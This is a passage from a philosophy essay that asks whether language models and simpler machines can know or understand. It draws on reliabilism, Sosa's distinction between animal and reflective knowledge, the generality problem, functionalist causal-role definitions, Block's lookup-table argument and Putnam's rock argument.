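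This objection comes earlier in the argument than BonJour's, because reliability is a feature of how beliefs arise and Brandom denies that the parrot has the belief at all. A reliabilist can agree that the parrot fails the belief condition and say that her theory is only about which beliefs are knowledge. But then reliability does not rule out the thermometer as a knower, and she still has to supply an account of belief that does.

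Brandom gives reliability some role in knowledge. In *Articulating Reasons* (2000), he describes an expert who can tell Toltec from Aztec pottery fragments by sight but distrusts these judgments and always waits for laboratory tests. Her colleagues have noticed that her first impressions are nearly always right, and Brandom thinks they may credit her with knowledge before the tests come back. Sellars required the speaker herself to know that her reports are reliable, whereas Brandom allows someone else to know this instead. The expert must still understand what "Toltec" implies, which a parrot does not.

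Critics often call language models "stochastic parrots", a phrase Emily Bender and colleagues introduced in 2021. Unlike Brandom's parrot, which sees red things but can't say what follows from something's being red, a text-only language model has never seen anything red but can continue "The ball is red, so it is not" with "green". If drawing such consequences is what the parrot can't do, the model at least appears able to do it, and the remaining complaint is that the model has no contact with red things.

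Gomes and Shyam (2024), in *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*, argue that knowledge does not need direct contact of this kind. They draw on the philosopher Alexander Bird's view that what someone already knows can serve as evidence for further knowledge just as well as what she sees or touches. People have recorded what they found out for centuries, so the patterns in their writing depend on how the world is. A historian who has never met Napoleon can know where he died, because her sources lead back to people who were there. Gomes and Shyam acknowledge that removing this objection does not show that current systems know anything. Their argument also shows at most that text can be a source of knowledge. Written records also contain forgeries and honest mistakes, and a reader who repeated whatever was most common in them would sometimes repeat those.

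### Sosa's two kinds of knowledge

Ernest Sosa accepts both the reliabilist's point and much of BonJour's. In *Knowledge in Perspective* (1991) he distinguishes animal knowledge from reflective knowledge. Animal knowledge is a more or less direct response to the facts through abilities such as sight and memory. Reflective knowledge also requires some understanding of how one came by the belief and why it can be trusted. On this view a dog can know that its owner is at the door. A woman who hears her son's key can know in the same way that he is at the door, and she can also explain why the sound is good evidence.

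Sosa made his account of animal knowledge more exact in *A Virtue Epistemology* (2007) by comparing a belief to an archer's shot. Suppose a gust blows a skilful shot off course and another gust blows it back, so that it hits the target. The shot is accurate and skilful, but it isn't accurate *because* it is skilful. Similarly, Sosa says that a belief is animal knowledge only if it is true because of the believer's competence. Smith's belief about the ten coins fails this test because his careful counting has nothing to do with the coins in his own pocket that make the belief true.

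This distinction lets us say that Norman and Truetemp have animal knowledge, if their odd powers count as competences of theirs, but lack reflective knowledge. That explains why people are torn over whether the two know. A critic may object that this merely gives each side its own sense of "know", but that is a bit unfair, because the distinction affects what we should expect of a knower. Truetemp will be right about the temperature today, but if his device goes wrong tomorrow, he will have no idea that anything has changed, whereas someone who understood the source of their own beliefs would know what to check.

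Sosa's distinction splits the question of whether a machine knows something into two questions, which may have different answers. It leaves open whether machines can have reflective knowledge. An engineer could give a thermostat a spare sensor and a circuit that ignores the main one whenever the two disagree. The circuit checks the thermostat's reliability, but it seems wrong to say that the thermostat now understands why its readings can be trusted. Sosa requires a belief about the original belief, so the problem of what makes a machine's state a belief arises again for this second belief.

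### Reliable at what?

A single event has no success rate, because it happens once and the resulting belief is either true or false. To say how reliable a process is, we have to treat it as an example of a type and ask how often processes of that type produce true beliefs. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman argued in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (1998) that every process belongs to countless types and that reliabilists had no principled way to pick the right one. When a man looks out of his window and comes to believe there is a maple tree outside, he is using his eyes, identifying a tree by its leaves, and forming a belief on a weekday. All three descriptions are correct, but they describe types with different success rates.

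Suppose a language model completes "The Louvre stands in a city that belongs to the country of __" with "France", and a process must succeed at least 90 per cent of the time to yield knowledge. The success rates in this table are invented.

| Type of process | Invented success rate | Does the model know? |
|---|---|---|
| Answering any factual question | 78% | No |
| Answering a geography question | 97% | Yes |
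| Completing this exact wording | 60% | No |

All three rows describe the same calculation and the same true answer. The model's success rate on the exact wording is below 100 per cent because many chatbots choose among likely tokens partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. If the program always chose the most likely token, its success rate on that wording would be either 100 per cent or zero. Every true answer, even a fluke, would then come from a perfectly reliable process, and the theory would no longer distinguish knowledge from luck.

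The problem also affects Henry and his barn. Brandom points out that if the district of fake barns lies in a state where all the other barns are real, Henry is reliable at spotting barns in the state but not in the district. If the rest of the country is full of fakes, he is unreliable in the country as a whole. Henry, his eyes and the barn are the same in all three descriptions. Armstrong had faced a similar problem. If the property H could include every detail of one occasion, the law connecting belief and truth would cover only that occasion and would hold trivially, so he required H to be something that could really recur. This requirement excludes the narrowest types but leaves a great many others.

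James Beebe proposed a solution in 2004 that seems well suited to computers. He first groups processes that solve the same kind of problem by the same procedure in the same sort of system. He then takes the widest class within that group that cannot be split further in a way that changes the success rate. For the model in the table, "geography question" is too wide because the wording affects the success rate, so the class shrinks to something like questions with that exact wording, and the model does not know. In 2013 Julien Dutant and Erik Olsson objected that one can nearly always keep finding such splits until each remaining class contains only successes or only failures. Beebe's rule then again implies that every true answer is perfectly reliable.

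Another option is to let the purposes of the person asking decide which questions matter. A teacher choosing a model to help with geography homework cares about geography questions in general, while a firm that will send the model the same sentence ten thousand times cares about that sentence. The teacher and the firm can then give different answers about whether the model "knows", and both can be right. This is sensible for anyone buying a model, but it gives no single answer to someone who wants to find out a fact about the model itself.

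The generality problem also arises for people, but it causes less trouble in practice. A woman who knows that Berlin is the capital of Germany will say so however the question is worded, as long as she understands it. The problem is hard to ignore with the model that Fierro and colleagues describe, which outputs "Berlin" for one wording and "Hamburg" for another.

### Knowledge through an instrument

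Yildirim and Paul apply the idea of reliable success to language models. Working out what a writer was doing helps to predict how the text continues. A paragraph that begins "In summary" is likely to repeat the main points of what came before, and an English sentence next to a French one may be its translation. They call this the task structure of the text and suggest that a model has instrumental knowledge if it picks up this structure and uses it to predict the text.

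Yildirim and Paul's 2023 preprint defines instrumental knowledge as knowledge of true propositions that a system has because of its abilities. A system shows that it has instrumental knowledge of a proposition when the proposition is true, the system can arrive at it in response to an ordinary question, and the system can also do a wide range of other tasks, giving answers that are mostly true and relevant. Requiring a wide range of tasks rules out a doll that says "Paris is in France" when a child pulls its string. The abstract of the 2024 published article instead describes instrumental knowledge as "knowledge gained by using next-word generation as an instrument". This is closer to Goldman's theory because it concerns where the knowledge came from as well as what the system can do.

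Yildirim and Paul contrast this kind of knowledge with worldly knowledge, which people have when they grasp a fact by using a mental model of how things in the world affect one another. A person asked whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball can imagine the box tipping off. Yildirim and Paul asked GPT-4, a leading model at the time, this question ten times, and every time it correctly answered that the ball on the box is easier. When they replaced "ball" with "sphere" and "box" with "cube", it wrongly answered eight times out of ten that the cube on the sphere is easier.

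Their explanation is that the model may have been comparing how plausible the two phrases were, given the patterns in its training text, and that this works less well for rarer phrases. Twenty answers from one old model cannot establish that, but they illustrate the generality problem. The model was right ten times out of ten on the ball wording, but at most 12 times out of 20 on both wordings together. A reliabilist who wants to say whether GPT-4 knew which was easier must first decide which of these success rates counts.

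### The map and the way home

In their reply, Goddu and colleagues write that a map does not know the way home and that an abacus is not clever at arithmetic. They regard both as tools, which can be neither knowledgeable nor ignorant, and attribute the knowledge to the people who make and use them. They put language models in the same category. In their view, a model has no task of its own, and its answers are true and relevant by the standards of the users who want their questions answered.

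A map knows nothing, but this may not be because it is a tool. A blind man uses his guide dog to get home, and the dog can know the way. Goddu and colleagues could answer that the dog also has purposes of its own, such as getting its dinner. The argument then depends on whether a knower must have purposes of its own, and the comparison with a map gives it little support. A map also differs from a language model in leaving all the work to its reader, who has to find her position and plan the route. A satellite navigation system does some of that work, and people disagree more about whether it knows anything.

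In *Knowledge and the State of Nature* (1990), Edward Craig distinguished an informant, who tells people things, from a mere source of information, from which they can find things out. A tree stump is a source of information about the tree's age, because anyone can count the rings. Craig thought that people developed the concept of knowledge to pick out good informants. A thermometer is plainly a source. A language model resembles an informant because it answers questions in words, but unlike most human informants, it may not care whether the person asking gets what she needs.

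Goddu and colleagues also argue that no amount of prediction can supply the idea of making something happen, which they think people acquire from their own and others' purposeful actions. Someone who watches coloured lights on her wall repeatedly go green, yellow, red can soon predict the next colour. She may still have no idea that a traffic light outside her window is producing them, or what would make them stop.

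The example shows that successful prediction does not guarantee an understanding of causes. The stronger claim, that prediction can never lead to such understanding, needs more support. The woman sees only the lights, whereas a language model's training text contains many reports of what happened when somebody cut the power or replaced a bulb. Astronomers also know what causes eclipses, although nobody has moved the Moon to find out. Goddu and colleagues might reply that astronomers could not have understood this without first learning about causes by pushing and pulling things as children. That is a claim about how humans come to understand causes, and it would take a further argument to show that there is no other way to understand them.

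Yildirim and Paul replied in the same journal in 2024 with *Response to Goddu et al.: New ways of characterizing and acquiring knowledge*. As its title suggests, they still hold that there may be more than one kind of knowledge and more than one way to get it. Their original article had made a similar distinction, crediting language models with instrumental knowledge outright but saying that it would take a "leap of faith" to suppose that the models also have the causal understanding that worldly knowledge requires. The traffic-light example therefore counts mainly against the claim they were unsure of. The argument from the map is more damaging, because if it is sound, language models do not have instrumental knowledge either.

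### Why not the thermostat?

L. A. Paul returned to the idea in January 2026. On her account, instrumental knowledge is the reliable, successful use of an instrument, such as next-word prediction. The account also includes notions of instrumental belief and of the instrument's proper use. A builder with a spirit level shows why both are needed. She lays the level on a shelf, sees the bubble settle in the middle and concludes that the shelf is straight. If there is a crumb under one end of the level, but a slight bend in the level cancels out its effect, she is right by luck. If she never looks at the level, the bubble still settles in the middle, but she forms no belief about the shelf.

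The builder is separate from her spirit level, but in a language model, the system that is supposed to use next-word prediction is the same system that does the predicting. This doesn't necessarily refute the account, since a person's eyes are part of her and she still uses them to find out what is in front of her. But a person also does many other things with what she sees. If a model has instrumental knowledge in the same sense, it is unclear which part of its activity is the instrument and which part is the use.

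A thermostat, too, seems to use an instrument reliably and successfully, because its metal strip keeps the room warm year after year. Paul excludes thermostats because they lack adaptive, generative, goal-directed behaviour. That requirement would be ad hoc if its only purpose were to keep thermostats from counting as knowers. One way to check is to apply the three criteria to cases that nobody had in mind when choosing them.

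The term "goal-directed" does not clearly exclude thermostats. Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow proposed in 1943 that behaviour has a purpose when a system corrects itself according to its distance from some end state. A thermostat does this when it turns on the heating in a cold room. A stricter definition could require, for example, that a system can weigh its goals against each other or give them up, but it is then harder to be sure that a language model has any goals.

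Requiring adaptiveness has the opposite problem, because it could exclude some people. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could form almost no lasting memories of new facts, but he still knew many things he had learned as a child. He could also follow a conversation for as long as it held his attention. A language model whose weights no longer change is in a somewhat similar position, since it can respond to what a user said a minute ago but keeps none of it for the next conversation. Some modern thermostats, by contrast, learn when a family gets up and adjust the heating to suit. If adapting were the important thing, those thermostats would be better candidates for knowledge than older ones with a metal strip.

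The requirement that behaviour be generative is easier to defend. A thermostat can only turn the heating on or off, whereas a language model can answer questions that no one has asked before. The 2023 preprint already required a wide range of successful answers when explaining what kind of ability instrumental knowledge is, and it did not mention thermostats. The requirement also has a justification that does not depend on thermostats. If a device does only one thing, describing its mechanism fully explains its success, and saying that it knows something adds no further explanation, but when a system gets thousands of unfamiliar questions right, we still have to explain what its successes have in common.

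But Block's imaginary machine, which looks up every reply in a vast table, would also give good answers to questions that no one had asked before. If that is enough for instrumental knowledge, his machine has it. To exclude the machine, one would have to require a generative system to work out its answers from what it has already learned. Two systems could then be equally reliable on every possible question while only one of them knew the answers, because their inner states were connected differently.

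## Knowing and understanding as a causal role

Some philosophers hold that a state's causes and effects, including its effects on the system's other states, make it the state it is. On their view, a state is the belief that Paris is in France because it has the causes and effects of that belief.

### Defining a state by what it does

In the 1960s Hilary Putnam compared mental states to the states in a machine table, which gives the machine's output and next state for every combination of state and input. Block's *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978) gives the example of a machine that sells Coke for ten cents and accepts nickels (five cents) and dimes (ten cents).

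| Coin | In state S₁ | In state S₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Nickel | No output; go to S₂ | A Coke; go to S₁ |
| Dime | A Coke; stay in S₁ | A Coke and a nickel; go to S₁ |

S₂ is whatever state the machine enters after one nickel and in which a second nickel buys a Coke. The table doesn't specify what that state is made of, so it could be the position of a lever or a charge in a circuit. Nobody thinks a drinks machine believes it has received five cents, but Putnam's idea was that a vastly longer table could describe a person, whose mental states would be states in that table.

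David Lewis worked out a method in 1972 that starts from what people ordinarily say about the mind. One writes down what causes a state and what it causes, replaces its name with a variable, and says that whatever fits the pattern is that state. Block illustrates this with a tiny theory of pain, on which skin damage causes pain, pain causes worry and a cry of "Ouch", and worry causes a wrinkled brow. With "pain" and "worry" replaced, the definition reads:

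x is in pain if and only if there are states F₁ and F₂ such that skin damage causes F₁, F₁ causes both F₂ and a cry of "Ouch", F₂ causes a wrinkled brow, and x is in F₁.

The definition is not circular, because no mental-state words remain on its right-hand side, but it is much too easy to satisfy. Someone could build a machine with artificial skin, a movable brow, a recording of "Ouch" and two suitable inner states, and by this definition it would be in pain. Lewis would reply that the full theory of pain is far longer. The quality of a role definition therefore depends on how much it includes.

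Knowing also cannot consist only of a role inside the system. Block imagines an exact copy of a man, made a moment ago. The copy's inner states all have the same roles as the man's, but only the man remembers his bar mitzvah, because the copy never had one. The copy also doesn't know that it had a bar mitzvah, since its belief that it did is false. So an inner role can at best define belief, and knowledge also requires truth and a suitable link to the facts. This suits reliabilists, who still need an account of belief.

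### Adding clauses to the thermostat

Suppose a state counts as the belief that the room is cold if cold in the room causes it and it causes the heating to come on. A working thermostat has such a state. A rock in the room doesn't, because the cold cools the rock but this doesn't turn on the heating. This result depends on naming a particular effect. If the state could have any effect at all, the rock might qualify, because dew can form on a cold rock.

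The definition can cover the other devices if it requires only that a fact causes the state and that the state causes behaviour suited to the fact. The small look-up table LOOK-UP meets it because somebody timed a falling object and typed in the distance, and that entry now produces the right answer. A language model also meets it, since the fact about Paris shaped its weights through what people wrote, and the weights lead it to answer "France".

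A further clause requires that the state combine with others to produce new ones, as the beliefs that the Louvre is in Paris and that Paris is in France produce the belief that the Louvre is in France. The simple thermostat fails this requirement because it has nothing to combine its one reading with. LOOK-UP also fails. It has many entries, but none affects another, so erasing the entry for two seconds would leave the entry for three unchanged.

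The clause has to be about inner states, because requiring only good answers would not exclude a large enough lookup table. Block's table of every possible conversation would give the correct country for the Louvre, as would a system that worked it out from the location of Paris. But the table would store its reply about the Louvre as a separate entry, so changing the entry about Paris would not affect that reply.

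Language models answer many questions that require putting two facts together, so they appear to understand. But their answers might come from regularities in text that have little to do with what the words mean. Titus (2024), in *Does ChatGPT have semantic understanding?*, turns this worry into a condition she calls the Functioning Criterion. A system understands only if the meanings of its states help to explain why it goes from one state to another and why it behaves as it does. She does not require meanings to be an extra force inside the machine. A calculator shows 12 for 3 × 4 because of its voltages, but we explain why those voltages lead to that display by saying that the circuit multiplies.

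Titus argues that language models, up to the version of ChatGPT available in 2023, do not meet this condition. Developers train them to predict where words occur, which correlates with what the words mean, so a model can produce meaningful text by tracking word positions alone. For example, "policeman" and "man" occur in similar sentences, but so do the opposites "hot" and "cold".

Her argument relies heavily on what developers train the models to do. As Millière and Buckner pointed out, the training task does not fully describe what a trained model does, and keeping track of what words are about may be a good way to predict them. Titus considers this possibility and thinks researchers could test it by examining which inner states cause which others, but she did not find the evidence then available convincing. So the clause about inference excludes the thermostat and LOOK-UP, but it does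 not settle the case of language models without experiments on their inner states.

Another clause could require that the state change in response to evidence against it. If a user pastes in a report that a company has moved from Leeds to York, a language model will usually place the company in York, but only for the rest of that conversation. The system therefore meets the requirement if it includes the current conversation, but not if it is only the model's weights. The clause also cannot be absolute, since many people keep some beliefs whatever the evidence.

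A belief also serves more than one goal. Someone who thinks the room is cold may put on a jumper or move a sick cat nearer the radiator, whereas the thermostat's state only controls the heating. A language model can use the same fact about Paris to plan a holiday, translate a sentence or set a quiz. Goddu and colleagues would say that these are the user's goals. If the clause requires the system to have its own goals, we also need to define wanting.

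A functionalist would need to define desire in any case, because no belief causes much behaviour by itself. A woman who believes the room is cold turns on the heating only if she wants to be warmer and doesn't think the boiler is dangerous. Lewis's method can handle this by defining belief and desire together, as the toy theory did with pain and worry. But then we cannot check whether a machine believes something by looking for one state with the right causes and effects, because the machine needs something like the whole network of beliefs and desires.

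A system can satisfy one of the added clauses without satisfying those before it. A thermostat with a spare sensor can reject a bad reading without drawing any inferences. A household controller can use one temperature reading to run the boiler, close the blinds and warn about frozen pipes, but be unable to combine that reading with any other information. Someone who wants to exclude both devices has to say which clauses are essential, or how many are enough.

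### Too lenient or too strict

A theory can be too lenient and credit minds to things that have none, which Block calls "liberalism", or too strict and deny minds to things that have them, which he calls "chauvinism". He doubts that any role definition can avoid both. The machine that cries "Ouch" shows how a thin definition is too lenient. One could make the definition stricter by adding what psychologists discover about people, such as their tendency to remember the first and last items on a list better than those in the middle. But then a visitor from another planet who remembered every item equally well would fail the definition, and that would be a poor reason to deny that she believes anything.

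Block makes this point most forcefully about inputs and outputs. A role definition removes the words for mental states but keeps the words for the system's inputs and outputs. If those words describe light reaching the eyes and movements of arms and legs, the definition excludes an intelligent creature shaped like a snake, or one that communicates by magnetic fields. It would also exclude a language model that takes in and produces only text, regardless of how the model works internally.

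Suppose the definition instead says only that there are inputs and outputs, without describing them. For this case, Block imagines a rich man who gains control of Bolivia's economy and arranges its finances to match his own mental organisation. Money flowing in and out of the country plays the part of sights and movements, and quantities such as growth rates play the part of beliefs and desires. Block is certain that the economy would have no mental states, however cleverly it was arranged.

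A physical description somewhere between these two might be broad enough to include the snake and narrow enough to exclude Bolivia. Block gives a reason to doubt that such a description exists. He imagines someone so badly burned that his best way of communicating is to produce Morse code in his brain waves, thinking an exciting thought for a dot and a dull one for a dash. His brain activity is now part of his output. If mental states can take endlessly many physical forms, as functionalists say, then so can inputs and outputs. Block says this puts the burden on anyone who thinks a suitable description exists, though he does not regard it as a proof.

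The dilemma is probably less severe for beliefs than for pain. A definition of believing that Paris is in France can require a causal link to Paris without mentioning eyes or ears, so a traveller, a blind reader and a text-only program could all meet its input condition. Outputs are harder to define because "behaviour suited to the fact" must mean behaviour suited to some goal, and a functionalist has to define goals without assuming a mind that has them.

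Saying that belief comes in degrees also helps only a little. Perhaps there is no sharp line between a frog and a thermostat, just as there is no exact number of hairs at which a man becomes bald. But Block's objection is that the Bolivian economy could match a person's organisation completely and still have no mind, so he would not call it a borderline case.

### A table of every conversation

The case for looking inside a system rests largely on the example of a huge look-up table. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) argues against the idea that intelligence is the capacity to give sensible replies to any series of remarks. Block uses "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason at all, as even a slow pupil does.

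Block imagines a team of programmers who list every conversation that could be typed within an hour and in which one party replies sensibly. To keep the replies consistent, they might write what his Aunt Bertha would say. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine picks at random one of the listed conversations that begin with it and types the second sentence. When the interrogator answers, the machine does the same with the conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on. The machine always replies sensibly, but Block credits it with no more intelligence than a toaster.

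The list would be absurdly long. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the number of possible strings of 20 words is

10,000²⁰ = (10⁴)²⁰ = 10⁸⁰,

which is roughly the usual estimate of the number of atoms in the observable universe. Most of those strings are gibberish. Block instead starts from an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words and supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, possible conversations.

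Block thinks these numbers don't undermine his argument. If intelligence *is* the capacity for sensible replies, then nothing could have that capacity and lack intelligence, even in a universe with far more room for storage. One counterexample that involves no contradiction is therefore enough to refute the definition. The numbers do matter to the claim that sensible replies are good evidence of intelligence. Someone who gets an hour of sensible replies from an actual machine doesn't need to worry that it is searching a list of 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations.

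One objection is that Block has merely given "intelligent" a new meaning by adding a condition about what goes on inside. Block answers with a chess player who faces two grandmasters at once, playing black against one and white against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves to the other board. The player's moves look brilliant, but when we discover his method, we stop crediting him with the brilliance without changing the meaning of any word.

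Block thinks the table is unintelligent because its processing is so simple, not because its cleverness belongs to the programmers. He says that a table produced by a cosmic accident would be just as unintelligent. For Millikan, by contrast, the origin of a state determines whether it means anything.

Block admits that he cannot say exactly what richer processing would be enough, but he does not require it to be human. If Martians were excellent company but had psychological mechanisms quite different from ours, he would still call them intelligent. He needs only to exclude one sort of processing, just as someone can reject a definition of life that includes paper clips without knowing what life is.

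In *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2014), Drew McDermott questions whether the table is clearly mindless. He requires that it cover every possible exchange and that no thinking beings fill it in by acting out the replies. Instead, a program that models a human mind might supply the entries, and a routine procedure could convert that program, step by step, into a table that gives the same replies. McDermott argues that if the program could think, we cannot dismiss the possibility that the table thinks too.

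A defender of causal roles can point out that converting a program into a table preserves its replies but not the connections that produced them. A program that multiplies large numbers uses one rule for carrying digits again and again, but the finished table does not use that rule. Still, it may be hard to say at which step of the conversion thinking would stop, and Block's comparison with a toaster does not help with that.

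### What could make EQUATION understand more

The same issue arises with the small program LOOK-UP and its rival EQUATION, neither of which needs an impossible amount of storage. LOOK-UP scored higher on the test, yet many people feel that EQUATION understands falling objects better. Chen and colleagues sort the possible reasons into two basic accounts of understanding, one in terms of models and the other in terms of abilities, and two requirements that one can add to either account.

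On a model-based account, which led Dr Decode to prefer EQUATION, understanding consists in what a system has inside it, such as a representation of how things depend on one another. The danger is that an inner model may have no effect on what the system does. If scans showed that a student's brain encoded Newton's law of gravitation but she kept misapplying it, we would hesitate to say that she understood it.

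An ability-based account judges a system by what it can do, so its verdict on LOOK-UP and EQUATION depends on the questions they are asked. Asked how far an object falls in 2.37 seconds, EQUATION gives about 27.5 metres, while LOOK-UP gives no answer unless it has an entry for that time. Dr Benchmark, who preferred LOOK-UP for its higher score on the original test, could therefore change his mind without looking inside the programs. Further questions could not change his mind about Block's table of conversations, because it has an entry for every question he could ask in the time allowed.

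A functional account might also require a system to have the right sort of history. For example, an image classifier may sort pictures into a category labelled only "949", and what it understands by that category may depend on the strawberries in its training pictures. LOOK-UP plausibly has the right sort of history if its entries come from measuring real objects falling through air. Chen and colleagues think this might justify crediting it with a narrow understanding of those falls, but not of gravity. They don't specify where EQUATION's formula came from, though it probably has some relevant history too.

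The other possible addition is conscious experience, because someone who has never felt grief may not fully understand a grieving friend. Adding it does not help us choose between LOOK-UP and EQUATION, since the example gives no reason to think that either program has experiences.

A causal-role account combines the two basic accounts by requiring inner states and requiring them to do something. If EQUATION stores g as a separate number, someone can change it from 9.8 to 1.6, roughly the value on the Moon, and the program will calculate that an object falls 3.2 metres there in two seconds. LOOK-UP would need a new set of measurements. EQUATION can therefore answer one of the "what if things had been different" questions that Woodward connects with understanding. It still cannot predict that a falling cup will break, so it understands very little, if anything.

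EQUATION's formula is also strictly false of objects falling through air. Some philosophers think that understanding requires accurate representations, while others point out that scientists understand a great deal by using frictionless planes and other things that do not exist. Those who take the second view can credit EQUATION with some understanding of real falls despite its lower score.

### A finite structure that produces the answers

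Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, tries to turn the difference between storing answers and working them out into a number. Choi defines a system's intelligence density as

I = log₂ N / C,

where N is the number of independent outputs the system can give and C is the length in bits of a complete description of it. Two outputs are independent if having one does not help to describe the other more briefly. A system knows a domain if N grows without limit as the domain grows while C stays the same.

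Suppose, using invented numbers, that each entry in LOOK-UP takes 20 bits and the whole of EQUATION takes 500. With 100 entries, LOOK-UP has a density of 6.6 / 2,000, or about 0.003. With a million entries, its density falls to about 0.000001, because its description grows much faster than the logarithm of the number of answers. EQUATION has a density of about 0.02 for times of three digits and about 6.6 for times of a thousand digits, and the density keeps rising as the times get longer. On this definition, EQUATION counts as knowing, whereas LOOK-UP only memorises.

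The definition itself does not require correct answers, so a program that computed ½ × g × t³ would satisfy it as well as EQUATION does. Choi treats correctness as a separate matter that depends on the chosen domain, but includes it when explaining what it takes to perform a task. If we add correctness as a condition, EQUATION knows how objects fall in a vacuum, where its formula is right. It is much less clear that EQUATION knows how they fall in air, where it got only 76 per cent of the answers right.

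The rock is a harder case for Choi's measure than it looks. Choi gives it a density of about zero because its responses to different conditions are almost entirely predictable from one another. Yet a stone dropped from a tower has a fixed structure, and until it lands it falls the right distance for any given time, with air resistance included. The distance for 2.01 seconds is easy to predict from the distance for 2 seconds, but the same is true of EQUATION's answers. Choi counts an algorithm's answers as independent because two long inputs typically have little in common, but that applies equally to two times of many digits, whether one gives them to a program or to a stone.

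Choi could reply that nobody can time the stone's fall or measure its distance to a thousand digits, whereas EQUATION can handle more digits if it has more paper to work on. That difference is real, but it makes the stone's failure a matter of precision, which is rarely why people deny that stones know physics. The clause about inference gives a better reason, because a falling stone does not use the distance it has fallen to work out anything else.

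This precise definition also implies, oddly, that a circuit that adds numbers of a fixed length does not know addition, because longer numbers need a bigger circuit. A program that applies one rule repeatedly does know addition, even if it and the circuit give the same answer to every sum anyone will ever ask. A role theorist may welcome this result because it depends on how the answers are produced, but it will surprise someone who thinks that knowing how to add is just being able to do sums.

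Block had already considered a related proposal, on which intelligence is the capacity to give sensible replies without the amount of searching growing explosively. He suspected that human minds may only postpone this growth until a task becomes long enough. He also described a computer that imitates a person by calculating the movements of every particle in her body. It applies the same equations over and over, so the older restriction would not exclude it, and neither would Choi's if its replies are varied enough. Block thought this computer would not be intelligent, but acknowledged that he had not given a full argument. Many functionalists would disagree, because the simulation might contain states that play all the roles of her beliefs.

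Choi also classes language models as knowers, since a fixed set of weights can produce endless new text. But endless text is easy to produce, so whether a model knows depends mostly on whether its text is correct, which has to be checked one domain at a time. Choi does not claim to have shown that such models understand. For Choi, knowing is having the structure that generates the answers, while understanding concerns how a system acquires or changes that structure. EQUATION, which never changes its formula, would know without understanding.

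### Putnam's rock

Role definitions assume that there is a fact about which states a thing has. Putnam, who had introduced the machine tables, later argued that objects meet such definitions far too easily. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), he offered a proof that every ordinary object implements every finite automaton without inputs. A finite automaton is a machine with a limited number of states and fixed rules for moving between them; a traffic light on a timer is one without inputs.

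Suppose an automaton goes through states A, B, C and then A again. Over four minutes, a rock's exact physical state keeps changing, because its atoms jostle and outside influences never stop, and it never repeats. If its states in the four minutes are r₁, r₂, r₃ and r₄, we can define A as "r₁ or r₄", B as r₂ and C as r₃. The rock has then gone through A, B, C and A, and the laws of physics took it from each state to the next. With other groupings, the same four minutes will match any other automaton of this kind.

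In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), John Searle similarly suggested that the wall behind him was running WordStar, an early word-processing program, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same structure as the program. He concluded that computation exists only relative to an observer who assigns it. If he is right, whether a machine has the states that make up a belief also depends on an observer.

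The simplest definition of the thermostat's belief excludes the rock, because it mentions cold as a cause and heating as an effect, and relabelling a rock's states cannot make it turn on a boiler. But Putnam extended his argument to automata with inputs and outputs. He held that if a system gives the right outputs for its inputs, we can group its inner states to fit *any* table that produces the same behaviour. If he is right, the table of conversations would have all of Aunt Bertha's inner states, and the clause about inference would no longer exclude it.

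David Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996). A traffic light implements its program partly because of what it would have done in other circumstances. If an engineer had set it to red at noon, it would have gone on to whatever comes after red. Putnam's groupings cover only what the rock actually did during those four minutes. If a walker had nudged the rock, its atoms would have entered a state outside A, B and C, and the construction does not specify what would have come next.

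Chalmers then showed that this requirement is easier to meet than one might hope. Suppose an object contains a clock, a part that reliably goes through a long series of different states, and a dial, a part that stays in whatever position it is put. If we let each dial position stand for a different starting point and group the combined states of clock and dial accordingly, the object will implement any automaton that takes no inputs, including what the automaton would have done from another starting point. A rock may well contain parts that serve as a clock and a dial.

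Putnam's "A" is a single label for the state of the whole system, but the state of a real program consists of many values stored in different places. Chalmers's main answer is therefore to require a separate physical part for each value. Each part must change as the program prescribes in response to the others, for every combination of values. A program with 100 memory cells, each holding 0 or 1, has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, combinations. Engineers build computers to respond correctly to all of them, but 100 parts of a rock are extraordinarily unlikely to do so by chance.

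The requirement also restores the difference between Aunt Bertha and the machine that searches the table of conversations. If her belief about Paris is a separate part of her state, changing it will also change what she says about the Louvre and which currency she packs. The machine has only its place in a list of conversations, and no change to any part of it would affect all the related replies at once.

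Choi answers Putnam differently, arguing that relabelling a wall's states does not create independent outputs, since each state is predictable from the one before. Predictability cannot be the whole reason, because on Choi's own account successive steps in a calculation are predictable in the same way. Choi's better argument is that the wall does not give different answers to different questions. This excludes automata without inputs, but leaves open how a system that does answer questions must be organised inside.

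Chalmers's reply doesn't change the fact that very simple automata are everywhere. A rock, for example, implements an automaton with one state that never changes. Almost anything will therefore still satisfy a definition of belief that has only a clause or two about inner states. The reply also needs some limit on what counts as a part, such as a requirement that different parts occupy different regions of space. Otherwise, someone could bring back the odd groupings one part at a time.

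It does not exclude the Bolivian economy either. The rich man in Block's story could set up thousands of separate accounts that respond to one another in all the required ways, including in situations that never arise. The economy would then actually have the same organisation as his mind, and not just be described that way. Chalmers accepts that a system with the right organisation would have a mind, whatever it was made of. Block would still say that an economy cannot have one, and the argument about rocks gives him no reason to change his view.

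## Knowing as what best predicts a system's behaviour

Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs or knowledge when ascribing them to it explains and predicts its behaviour well. Unlike functionalists who define belief by its causal role, they don't have to say which inner organisation a believer needs. A woman who knows nothing about brains can predict that her neighbour will take an umbrella if she knows that he has heard the forecast and hates getting wet. If the same reasoning works for a machine, interpretationists think that is enough for it to count as having beliefs.

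### Predicting by assuming good sense

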